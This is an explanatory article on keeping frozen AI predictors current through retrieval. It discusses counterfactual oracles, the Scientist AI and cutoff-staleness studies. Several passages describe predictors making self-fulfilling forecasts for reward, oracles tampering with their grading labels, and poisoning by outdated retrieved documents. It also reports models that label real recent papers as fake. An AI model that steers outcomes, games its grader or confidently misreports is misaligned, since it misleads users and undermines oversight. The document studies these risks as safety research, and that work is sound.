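# Keeping frozen predictors current through retrieval rather than weight updates

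## Why a predictor is frozen, and why it then falls behind

A frozen predictor is a computer model that estimates probabilities or answers questions, and whose internal settings no longer change once people start using it. Several proposals for safe artificial intelligence rely on one. Their designers want a system that forecasts the world without acquiring a reason to push the world towards its forecasts, so they train the model on a fixed body of data and let it learn nothing from what happens after it answers. As a result, the model's knowledge stops at a certain date. The obvious remedy is retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents when a question arrives and showing the model the results. However, retrieval may remove some of the safety that freezing provides.

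Most current predictors are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model an example, scores the model's answer against the correct one (the label), and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough repetitions, the weights store what the model has learned. Deployment begins when people start asking the model real questions.

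A model's context is the text it receives along with a question. Context affects only that answer and doesn't change the weights. Suppose a model's training data end a month before an election. If a user asks who won, the model can only guess. If the user pastes a news report of the result into the context, the model will answer correctly, but it will guess again for the next user who asks without providing the report.

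### Self-fulfilling predictions

A forecast that people read can change the thing it forecasts. This change is the forecast's performative effect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question-answering system that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the system enough, the prediction itself may bankrupt the company, in which case the forecast is accurate and the system gets full reward.

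To illustrate how the scoring goes wrong with invented numbers, suppose the share trades at 40 and, without any forecast, would end the week at either 30 or 50 with equal chances. The score is the squared error, so lower is better. An honest forecast of 40 misses by 10 either way, for an error of 100. If a forecast of 0 ruins the company and the share price falls to 0, its error is 0. If the company survives, its error is 900 or 2,500, which averages 1,700. The forecast of 0 therefore scores better on average only when the chance of ruin exceeds about 94%. A system might gain from making that forecast if everybody trusts it, but not if few people do.

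Both forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* defines a self-fulfilling prediction as one that matches what the model believes about the world once it has made that prediction. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the harmless forecast from the ruinous one.

Training shifts a model's weights towards the kinds of answer that scored well. If answers that moved the market scored well, the model will give more of them, even if it has no aim of ruining companies. This is training feedback, in which the results of deployed predictions adjust the weights or decide which model the developers keep. The second route is easy to overlook because it doesn't change any weights. If a firm runs two versions of a predictor for a year and keeps the one with the better record, it selects for whatever produced that record, including any ability to make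 forecasts come true.

If the same system is trained only on archives, it sees the company as it stood in some past week and has to predict the price a week later, which is already on file. A forecast of 0 for a company that survived scores badly, because a forecast made today cannot bankrupt a company in the past. Everitt and colleagues point out that in supervised learning, the ordinary kind of training on examples with known answers, the labels come from outside the system, so its answers cannot affect them and training does not reward it for steering outcomes.

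Freezing alone would not achieve this. Everitt and colleagues note that a deployed model with frozen parameters receives no reward but still behaves as if it were pursuing the reward it had during training. A predictor that learned to move markets before the freeze will keep moving them afterwards. The training data therefore have to be clean before the freeze, which then keeps later outcomes out of the training data.

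It is less clear how far training on clean data ensures that a predictor won't steer outcomes. Everitt and colleagues argue that a system trained this way keeps answering as if its answers made no difference, even when they do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* questions this, because the training data contain no case in which a prediction affected its own outcome. The model could have learned to predict what will actually happen, including the effects of its answer, or what would happen without the answer, and the data fit both. The doubt seems well founded, because the fact that training never rewarded steering doesn't guarantee that the trained model will never steer.

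### Two designs that remove the reward

The first design comes from work on oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release. They then ask how one could still get honest forecasts from it.

Their counterfactual oracle works as follows. The system produces an answer, which nobody has yet seen. In most cases the operators shut the system down with a reward of zero, whatever the answer was, and only then read it. Occasionally, with some small probability, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated program stores it, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the system according to how close it came. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this second case an erasure. In symbols, the reward is

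R = I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error is one such rule.

Only erased answers count towards the reward, and nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer cannot influence F in any case that counts. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of F *given that nobody reads the report*. In the share example, a forecast of 0 receives no reward if investors read it, however many companies it ruins, and an average penalty of 1,700 if the program erases it.

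Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on 26 fictional companies. When the forecast is erased so that nobody sees it, the profit of company number *i* is 26 − *i*. When the forecast is public, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6, and whose published forecast is 6, thus makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. They trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units on the erased episodes alone. Its error on those episodes fell to zero, but its error on the published forecasts did not. This is expected, because the network had learned what each company would earn if nobody saw a forecast. Once it has learned this perfectly, the actual profit after publication is 30% higher than the forecast.

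In reply to a question from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Armstrong (2019) argued in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a sequence predictor with no reward function can be counterfactual in the same way.

This approach depends on outcomes that a program can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking the oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The question is useful only if, whenever an erasure occurs, somebody tests the treatment and the program can grade the answer, because the quality of the answers people read depends on the grading of the answers they never see.

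The second design is the Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. A Scientist AI would explain observations and assign probabilities to its explanations. To keep it from covertly influencing the world, they suggest a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the world. They also suggest asking it for forecasts that assume it does not exist or has no effect. An election forecast, for example, would then leave out its own influence on voters.

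Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formally develop the central component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns Q(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability of *y* given *x* and all the training data. LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, gives an example in its plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

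The Predictor's training data include direct measurements, proofs and the results of executed computations as facts. They include most other material as communication-act records, which state that a named source said something at a given time without asserting that the statement is true. If a newspaper claimed that a company was insolvent, the Predictor would learn that the newspaper printed the claim, and would have to estimate whether the company was insolvent. Bengio and colleagues describe what this sorting must accomplish but provide no finished algorithm for it, so an important part of the Scientist AI is still only a specification.

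A predictor is frozen because its training must be consequence-invariant, which means, roughly, that no signal may reward or select it for what its deployed answers bring about. The rule also covers choosing between versions of a model. In the 2026 design, developers may choose among saved versions by their performance on the fixed dataset, but never by errors measured after deployment. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of releasing an answer if asked, but it never learns from how those effects turned out. If people later observe the effects, they may add the observations to an enlarged dataset for a new training run, but the model already in use stays as it is.

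### Stop learning, or keep learning

After deployment, the counterfactual oracle can keep learning from the occasional unread answer, whereas the Scientist AI Predictor stays frozen until a new version replaces it.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano wrote that the normal way to build a supervised system is to collect and label data, train on them, and deploy the result. This approach is simple but has two well-known weaknesses. The model may pick up accidental patterns that hold only in the training data, and the problem "is not stationary", so the training data become less relevant as the world changes. The textbook response to the second weakness is to keep gathering data during deployment and adjust the model periodically, but freezing the predictor rules out those adjustments.

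Christiano's own proposal, counterfactual oversight, closely resembles the counterfactual oracle. The system makes a decision, and a random draw then determines whether that case becomes a training example. The system cannot tell in advance which cases will be used for training, so those cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano thought this was more than most applications need and expected people to find something less demanding. He was interested in the fact that a robust solution exists for the extreme cases.

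The discussion thread *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* addresses the same point more bluntly. One commenter objected that if erasures are rare, useful feedback is rare too, so the oracle learns extremely slowly and might meanwhile hit on a dangerous answer by chance. Moving the learning to a separate training phase would fix that, but the commenter said this merely amounts to training a model in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and fixing, or almost fixing, its weights for deployment, which "isn't really original". A reply asked why the two could not be combined, with enough initial training to get a useful predictor and online learning (continued training during use) to handle later shifts. The objector agreed that this should work, so long as erasures were not too rare. Another comment answered the sandbox description by quoting Christiano's two weaknesses, to make the point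 that a model with fixed weights has no defence against changes in the world.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) treats a counterfactual oracle as, by definition, a system that never stops learning, which is how it can eventually adjust to any shift. Dai also warned that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, while it was still adjusting.

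Continued learning also carries a risk that the model will tamper with its own training labels, which came up in the comments under Dai's post. Dai had written that self-confirming predictions cannot happen as long as nothing but a simple, secure program sees the oracle's answer during training. Alex Turner replied that the program grades the answer against the output of a physical system, and that a capable enough oracle might find a way to affect that system. Christiano answered that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, would not push a model towards such tampering. If the tendency appeared anyway, it would be part of a separate problem, in which training produces a model with unintended aims. Dai came to think the problem was harder than he had supposed, because the model would have to behave as though it had no influence over the labels even if it did. The worry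 concerns systems far more capable than a share-price forecaster, but it is a reason to train on archives, since labels recorded years ago are much harder to tamper with than labels that don't yet exist.

An oracle that learns from outcomes also has to wait for them, so it learns nothing from a question about the next five years until those years have passed. A frozen predictor avoids this wait. Users can read every answer, nobody needs to build a tamper-proof grader for live events, and people use the same model that the developers tested, but that model becomes a little more out of date every day.

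A remark in the Arbital essay suggests a middle course between the two. Christiano usually imagined algorithms that take in data in sequence, so they can follow trends and anticipate changes from the information available instead of relying rigidly on past experience. He treated this as a separate ability, which counterfactual oversight permits but does not require. So a model can respond to news without being trained on how its earlier answers turned out.

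Retrieval for a frozen predictor relies on that separation. The weights don't change after training. For each question, a search program looks through a collection of recent documents and adds the relevant ones to the predictor's context, alongside the question. The Scientist AI Predictor could take these documents as part of *x* in Q(*y* | *x*), though supplying search results this way goes beyond training on a fixed dataset.

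If a predictor's training data end two years before it is asked about the same company, its weights contain nothing from the last two annual reports. Search supplies those reports, the current share price and this week's news, and the forecast improves. Nobody has used the outcomes of earlier forecasts to adjust the weights or choose which model to keep, so training feedback still appears to be absent. But the search may return news of what followed an earlier forecast, such as an article reporting that the price fell on Monday after investors read the predictor's Sunday forecast.

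## Knowledge cutoffs and what staleness costs

Whether retrieval is worth that risk depends partly on how much accuracy a predictor loses by being out of date. The loss grows with the time since the predictor's knowledge cutoff, and that date is hard to determine.

### Reported and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between this reported cutoff and the effective cutoff, which is the one shown by the model's answers and can differ from one subject to another. They imagine someone who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

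Their method relies on documents that exist in many dated versions. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives the *i*-th token a probability p_i after reading the ones before it, then

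perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_i)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is lower on text that resembles the training data, so the monthly version of Wikipedia with the lowest average perplexity is the one the model learned best. Cheng and colleagues take that month as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, though the low point is often shallow and they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

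Three open models trained on a public collection called the Pile best fit the Wikipedia of March 2020, the same month as the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama, another open model, best fits the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its training data include a copy from 2023.

These models' training data is public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for an explanation, and they found two. One is that new web crawls contain old pages. Most developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 includes many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, some on other websites. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data predate 2023.

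The other explanation is that the programs developers use to delete repeated documents miss near copies, including one pair that differed only in spacing. An old version of an article may therefore appear several times in the training data, while the newest version typically appears once.

Stricter deduplication doesn't necessarily help. The Pile's creators deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a deduplicated Pile, the effective cutoff was earlier and the sharp low point in perplexity disappeared. Anyone building a frozen predictor might therefore do better to repeat the newest documents deliberately.

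Perplexity requires access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models questions about the news. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven a week, about unpredictable events, such as the date of an actor's death. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct ones. An algorithm then divided the scores, in date order, into stretches with different averages, with a penalty for each extra division so that it ignored small fluctuations. The dates where the average drops are the likely cutoffs.

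| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Drops found by Pęzik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until a second drop close to its stated cutoff, and 0.05 on later events. Its knowledge had already thinned out almost two years before that cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 about ten months before its stated cutoff.

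Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a weakness, because developers may train a model to decline questions about recent events even when its training data cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its second drop. The detected date therefore reflects what a model will answer, which may be less than what its weights contain.

### The dates developers now give

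As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 came out that month, according to Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026), so its knowledge was already about four months out of date at release.

Anthropic also distinguishes between two kinds of cutoff. A model's training-data cutoff is the date its training data end. Its reliable knowledge cutoff, which may be earlier, is the date up to which its knowledge is extensive enough to depend on. One reason for a gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so a model whose data end in June has seen only a small part of what people will eventually write about May.

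For earlier models, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives cutoffs of January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of tools that check academic citations, compiles cutoffs for earlier models from other companies: September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, August 2025 for GPT-5.4, and January 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

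### What goes out of date

Facts go out of date at very different rates. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) contrast the capital of Alaska, which is unlikely to change in twenty years, with its governor, whom nobody could name that far ahead. A good predictor should be confident about the future capital and unsure about the future governor.

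The rules that connect facts can change too. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The measurement in the question was correct, but the model's rule for deciding what to do about it was out of date. This kind of error is harder to notice because nothing in the question looks recent. Retrieval can supply a missing name more easily than it can correct a habit of reasoning.

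Users also change what they ask. Dhingra and colleagues point out that a growing share of questions concerns things outside the period the training data cover. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of questions about older matters correctly and 40% of questions about newer ones. If the share of newer questions rises from 10% to 50%, overall accuracy falls from 85% to 65%, although the model does no worse on either kind.

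Finally, a model may be wrong about the present date. Nothing in frozen weights keeps track of time, and models are also unreliable at reporting when their own knowledge ends. Asked for its cutoff, Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop that Pęzik and colleagues detected. A predictor with the wrong date or cutoff cannot determine how out of date it is, and so cannot determine how much doubt to add.

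### Ignorance and overconfidence

A predictor can lack recent information and still be well calibrated. Suppose that officeholders change at a rate of 20% a year, and somebody asks a frozen predictor, 18 months past its cutoff, whether the last officeholder it knows of is still in office. The chance is 0.8 to the power 1.5, or about 0.72, so the predictor can give a calibrated answer without knowing what happened. An answer of 0.99 would ignore the time that has passed since the cutoff.

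The 0.72 is calibrated, which means that among all the cases in which the predictor gives this answer, the old officeholder is still there about 72% of the time. It is less sharp than an answer close to 0 or 1, and therefore less useful. With the squared error as the score, it is possible to separate the cost of ignorance from the cost of overconfidence. If the true chance is *p* and the predictor answers *q*, then

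expected error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the loss from not having recent information, which no honest answer can avoid, and the second is the loss from overconfidence.

| Time since cutoff | Chance that the old holder remains | Expected error, calibrated answer | Expected error, always 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 12 months | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 18 months | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
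| 36 months | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Always answering 0.5, which requires no knowledge, gives an error of 0.25. After 18 months, the overconfident predictor already does worse than that, while the calibrated one still does slightly better.

This calculation assumes a constant rate of change. A better predictor would use what it knows about the office, such as the date of the next election. The calculation also assumes that the predictor has the right cutoff. If its effective cutoff for this subject is three years before the reported one, as can happen with training data like RedPajama's, its information about the officeholder is four and a half years old, and the calibrated answer is 0.37.

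In principle, then, staleness should only make an honest predictor less sharp. Dhingra and colleagues found some sign that training can produce this behaviour. They trained models on news from 2010 to 2018, in one version with the year attached to each text, and asked them about later years. In models that saw all the training years equally, uncertainty grew fastest for facts that change often, as it should. But they describe this evidence as qualitative, and newer experiments are less encouraging.

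### What models answer when a fact has changed

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, examined outdated knowledge directly. They took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, an open database, about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company, along with the dates of every change. They turned these into 3,511 questions about the years 2010 to 2026 and put them to six open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They sorted the answers into five main knowledge states:

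- Stable-correct: the fact has not changed since the cutoff, and the model gets it right.
- Anachronism: the fact has not changed since the cutoff, but the model names an earlier holder. Llama 2 said that Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp.
- Obsolete-current: the fact has changed, and the model names whoever held the position at the cutoff. Llama 2 named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, by which time it was Shapiro.
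- Stale-recall: the fact has changed, and the model names somebody who had already left before the cutoff.
- Confabulation: the fact has changed, and the model gives a name that matches no past or present holder.

When a fact had changed, the six models mostly made up a name. Together they gave 2,139 confabulations, 454 stale-recall answers and 396 obsolete-current answers, the kind the officeholder example would lead one to expect most often. The models are small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and they also got many unchanged facts wrong, so larger models may behave differently.

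Wrong answers were also too confident. Elbadry and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one continuation. Average entropy rose from 1.12 for stable-correct answers to 1.99 for stale-recall and 2.93 for confabulation. But 31% of stale-recall answers were more confident than the median correct answer, and a filter for high entropy missed 55% of stale-recall answers.

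They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside a model as input when the model begins its answer, to detect whether the fact had changed since the cutoff. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have just learned that later years go with changed facts. They measured how often the probe ranked a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Existing methods, which look for uncertainty or for signs that an answer is correct, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

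Frozen weights cannot contain news of a later change, so the probe may instead be picking up signs that a fact was likely to change. Elbadry and colleagues conclude from experiments in which they strengthened the signal that it reflects competition between possible holders rather than staleness itself. When they removed the signal from Llama 2, none of the 300 answers they checked changed, so the model apparently contained information relevant to how far its answers could be trusted but did not use it.

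The paper's strongest check compares pairs of models on identical questions about facts that changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This result is less conclusive than it looks because each model has its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. The difference in labels alone could make two probes score the same question differently. The method also needs examples of facts known to have changed, and nobody has yet shown that it works on the largest models.

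### Recent papers mistaken for fabrications

Kim and colleagues found the same overconfidence in much larger models. They gave each model references to academic papers and asked whether each paper was real or fabricated, without letting the model look anything up. They then compared the rate of false positives, meaning real papers that the model called fabricated, between papers from 2021 to 2023 and 300 papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for the models' training data.

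| Model | False positives, 2021–2023 papers | False positives, 2024–2025 papers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% | +34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% | +49.5 |
| Mistral Large | 25.0% | 79.3% | +54.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% | +61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% | +0.1 |

A model that has never encountered a paper has no good reason to call it fake. The models could answer "uncertain", but GPT-5.1 did so for only 9 of the 448 references in the newer set, which included both real and fabricated ones. It treated not recognizing a paper as evidence that the paper was fake. The four models at the top of the table also caught more of the fabricated references in the newer set, but only because they rejected nearly every reference.

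The exact percentages depend partly on how the instructions were worded. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions and found that a model's false-positive rate moved by 10 to 37 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each model in the table had the same instructions for old and new papers, so wording doesn't explain why the rates rose, but other instructions might have produced larger or smaller rises.

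Reminding models that their knowledge has a cutoff and telling them to answer "uncertain" when in doubt came close to producing the desired behaviour only in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered "uncertain" for 49% of new references and 9% of old ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little and still rejected 47% of the real new papers it judged. GPT-5.1 made no false accusations among the new papers it still judged, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the new references and 53% of the old ones, which it had previously been willing to judge. In the officeholder example, this would be like answering 0.5 to every question, including those about the capital of Alaska.

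The two Claude models in the table may be evidence that good training can preserve calibration past the cutoff, but for Opus 4.7 this depends on when the cutoff was. Kim and colleagues found that it accepted 84% of the real papers whose authors it could not name, which offers some support. However, they had to infer its cutoff and put it no later than October 2025, whereas Anthropic gives January 2026. If Anthropic's date is right, the training data may include nearly all of the supposedly new papers, and the steady result is weak evidence about calibration past the cutoff.

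Anyone who relies on a frozen model through a company's servers cannot assume that its behaviour will stay the same just because its name does. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the older papers in September 2026, with the same model name, instructions and settings as in May. The false-positive rate of Opus 4.7 rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and they could not tell what had changed.

### How the loss grows with distance

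Accuracy declines gradually around a model's knowledge cutoff. In Kim and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 56% of real papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is eleven months later, rejected 28% and 57%. The later cutoff helped in both years, but GPT-5.4 still rejected more than a quarter of the 2024 papers, which its training data should have covered, so recency is only part of the problem.

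Dhingra and colleagues saw a similar decline in their much smaller models. On facts that change over time, the score for overlap with the correct answer (out of 100) fell from 28.1 for the training years to 19.8 for the next two years. Attaching the year to each training text raised these scores to 29.6 and 22.2, so the decline remained. When they trained models on single years, performance dropped faster for later years than for earlier ones.

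These experiments test whether a model can recall or recognise something that has already happened. Forecasting is different, because even a fully informed predictor can't be certain of the answer. Staleness in effect lengthens the forecast. If a predictor is two years past its cutoff, forecasting a share price one week ahead means forecasting 105 weeks ahead from the last price it has. If prices move roughly at random, the typical error grows with the square root of the time, so it is about ten times as large as for a predictor that has today's price. The same two years lengthen a ten-year forecast to twelve years, which raises the typical error by only about 10%. A frozen predictor without fresh documents may therefore be almost useless for questions about next week but still nearly as good as an up-to-date one on distant questions.

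## Conditioning on retrieved documents compared with changing the weights

Retrieval puts recent information in a predictor's context, while retraining puts it in the weights. An ideal reasoner would give the same forecast either way, but real models don't, and retrieval sometimes gives the better forecast.

### How retrieval works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced and named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their five-step system retrieved documents from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

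1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the articles into passages of 100 words, about 21 million in all. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. These lists form the index.
2. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a list of the same length.
3. The program scores passages by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It keeps the 5 or 10 passages with the highest totals, using a shortcut that avoids checking all 21 million.
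4. It joins the text of each passage to the question.
5. A language model reads the combined text and writes the answer.

The system reads each passage separately and averages the results. If *q* is the question, *z* a passage and *y* an answer, then

p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) × p(y | q, z)

where the sum runs over the passages kept, and p(z | q) is the weight that the ranking gives to each. Many later systems put all the passages into one context instead. They also often add a second ranking step, in which a slower and more accurate model reorders the first results. In agentic search, the language model writes its own queries, reads what comes back and decides whether to search again.

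Lewis and colleagues also tested whether a new index could update an old model. They listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year didn't match, it got 12% and 4% right. The weights were identical, so swapping the index changed which year's leaders the model could name.

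### Why an ideal predictor loses nothing

Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to approximate an exact Bayesian. Such a reasoner starts with a probability for every statement, called its prior, and revises these probabilities strictly by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Let P₀ be the prior and D the training dataset. After training on D, an exact Bayesian gives a statement *y* the probability P₀(y | D). If it then reads a document *x* in its context, the probability becomes

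P₀(y, x | D) / P₀(x | D) = P₀(y | x, D)

If the developers had added *x* to the dataset before training, the result would have been P₀(y | D, x). This is the same quantity, because the order of the evidence doesn't matter.

In the officeholder example, the old holder had a 0.72 chance of still being in office 18 months after the cutoff, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. Suppose the search finds a report naming a successor, and such a report is 50 times as likely if the office has changed hands as if it hasn't. Bayes' rule divides the odds by 50, to about 0.05 to 1, so the probability falls to about 0.05 and the expected squared error falls from 0.20 to about 0.05. A second report of the same quality would lower the probability to about 0.001 if it were independent of the first, but should barely change it if it were a copy.

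The equivalence holds only if *x* means the same thing in the dataset and in the context. If the dataset would have recorded that a newspaper named a successor, the context must also present this as a newspaper report, not as an established fact. An exact Bayesian would also account for how the search chose the document. If a search program favours dramatic news, it will find more reports of resignations than of people staying in office, so each report of a resignation should count for less.

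Neural networks only approximate this ideal, so training a network on a document and putting the document in its context may lead to different probabilities.

### When the search misses the document

A language model can't use a document that the search doesn't find, and a question in the wrong words may be enough to make the search miss it. In *Test-time Corpus Feedback*, a survey of retrieval methods, Rathee, V and colleagues (2025) point out that reranking can't recover a missed document, because it only reorders what the first search returned.

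Finding no report is also evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search is. Suppose the search finds a report of a successor 90% of the time if the office has changed hands, and 1.8% of the time if it hasn't (because of mistaken reports), which keeps the ratio of 50. If it finds nothing, the chance that the old holder remains should rise from 0.72 to 0.96. If the search finds only 30% of real changes, and mistaken reports fall in proportion, the chance should rise only to 0.78. The better search reduces the expected error from 0.20 to about 0.04, and the worse one reduces it to about 0.16.

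A predictor has to account for how reliable its search is. If it treats an empty result from a poor search as proof that nothing has changed, it will be as overconfident as a predictor that ignores its training cutoff.

### When memory and document disagree

Even when the search works, the retrieved document may contradict what the model learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied such conflicts in *ClashEval*, writing 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts and recorded whether six models of the time followed the document or kept the answer they gave without it.

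The models followed wrong documents far more often than they rejected correct ones. When only the document was right, they kept their own answer in 4% to 7% of cases. When only their own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

The plausibility of a document affected the models' answers to some extent. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 milligrams, when the correct figure was 30. It changed its answer to match a document that gave 30 and one that gave 45, but answered 20 again when the document gave 300. In general, the models followed a document less often the further it was from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their own answer, which is similar to how a Bayesian would behave.

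These rates don't show how often retrieval misleads a model in practice. Each question came with three or ten altered documents, so wrong documents were far more common than in an ordinary search. Following a document over the model's memory is sensible if most documents are right, but it fails when the errors are believable. Outdated documents are especially believable because they used to be correct.

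### Documents that used to be right

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this case in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. For example, routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks was once standard advice. They first asked a model about each reversal without a document. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with a document from a dated official source that supported the old answer.

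When the outdated document appeared under a neutral heading, Llama dropped 30% of its correct answers and Qwen dropped 37%. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the instructions told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. Across four open models and four subjects, the rate under this instruction ranged from 17% to 91%, with software lowest and medicine highest. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

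A model that follows a document because of an explicit instruction is doing what it was told, so the neutral rates of 30% and 37% are better evidence of poor judgement, though they come from only about 50 questions per model. Newer and more knowledgeable models aren't necessarily safer. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the questions correctly on its own, but it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document.

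In a further experiment with 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the old document was still valid in one version and had expired in the other. The models' answers changed little. But when the text also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 when a sentence gave the end date and in 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

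The large models can apparently apply an expiry date but don't infer one from a document's age. This is understandable, since most old documents remain true and a publication date alone doesn't show which are out of date. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher, which cut errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could cause the outdated document to rank higher.

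The problem is worse for a frozen predictor when guidance changes after the cutoff, because the weights contain only the old guidance and an outdated document matches them. The experiment counted only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, so its weights contained information that could have corrected for the document. When the weights are out of date too, the correction has to come from the collection, for example from a note on each outdated document giving the date it stopped applying and what replaced it.

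### Text from after the cutoff

A model may also treat a correct document as suspect because its date seems to be in the future. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and told it that the year was 2025. The model accused him of trickery. Its training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Once it could look up the date, it apologised and wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

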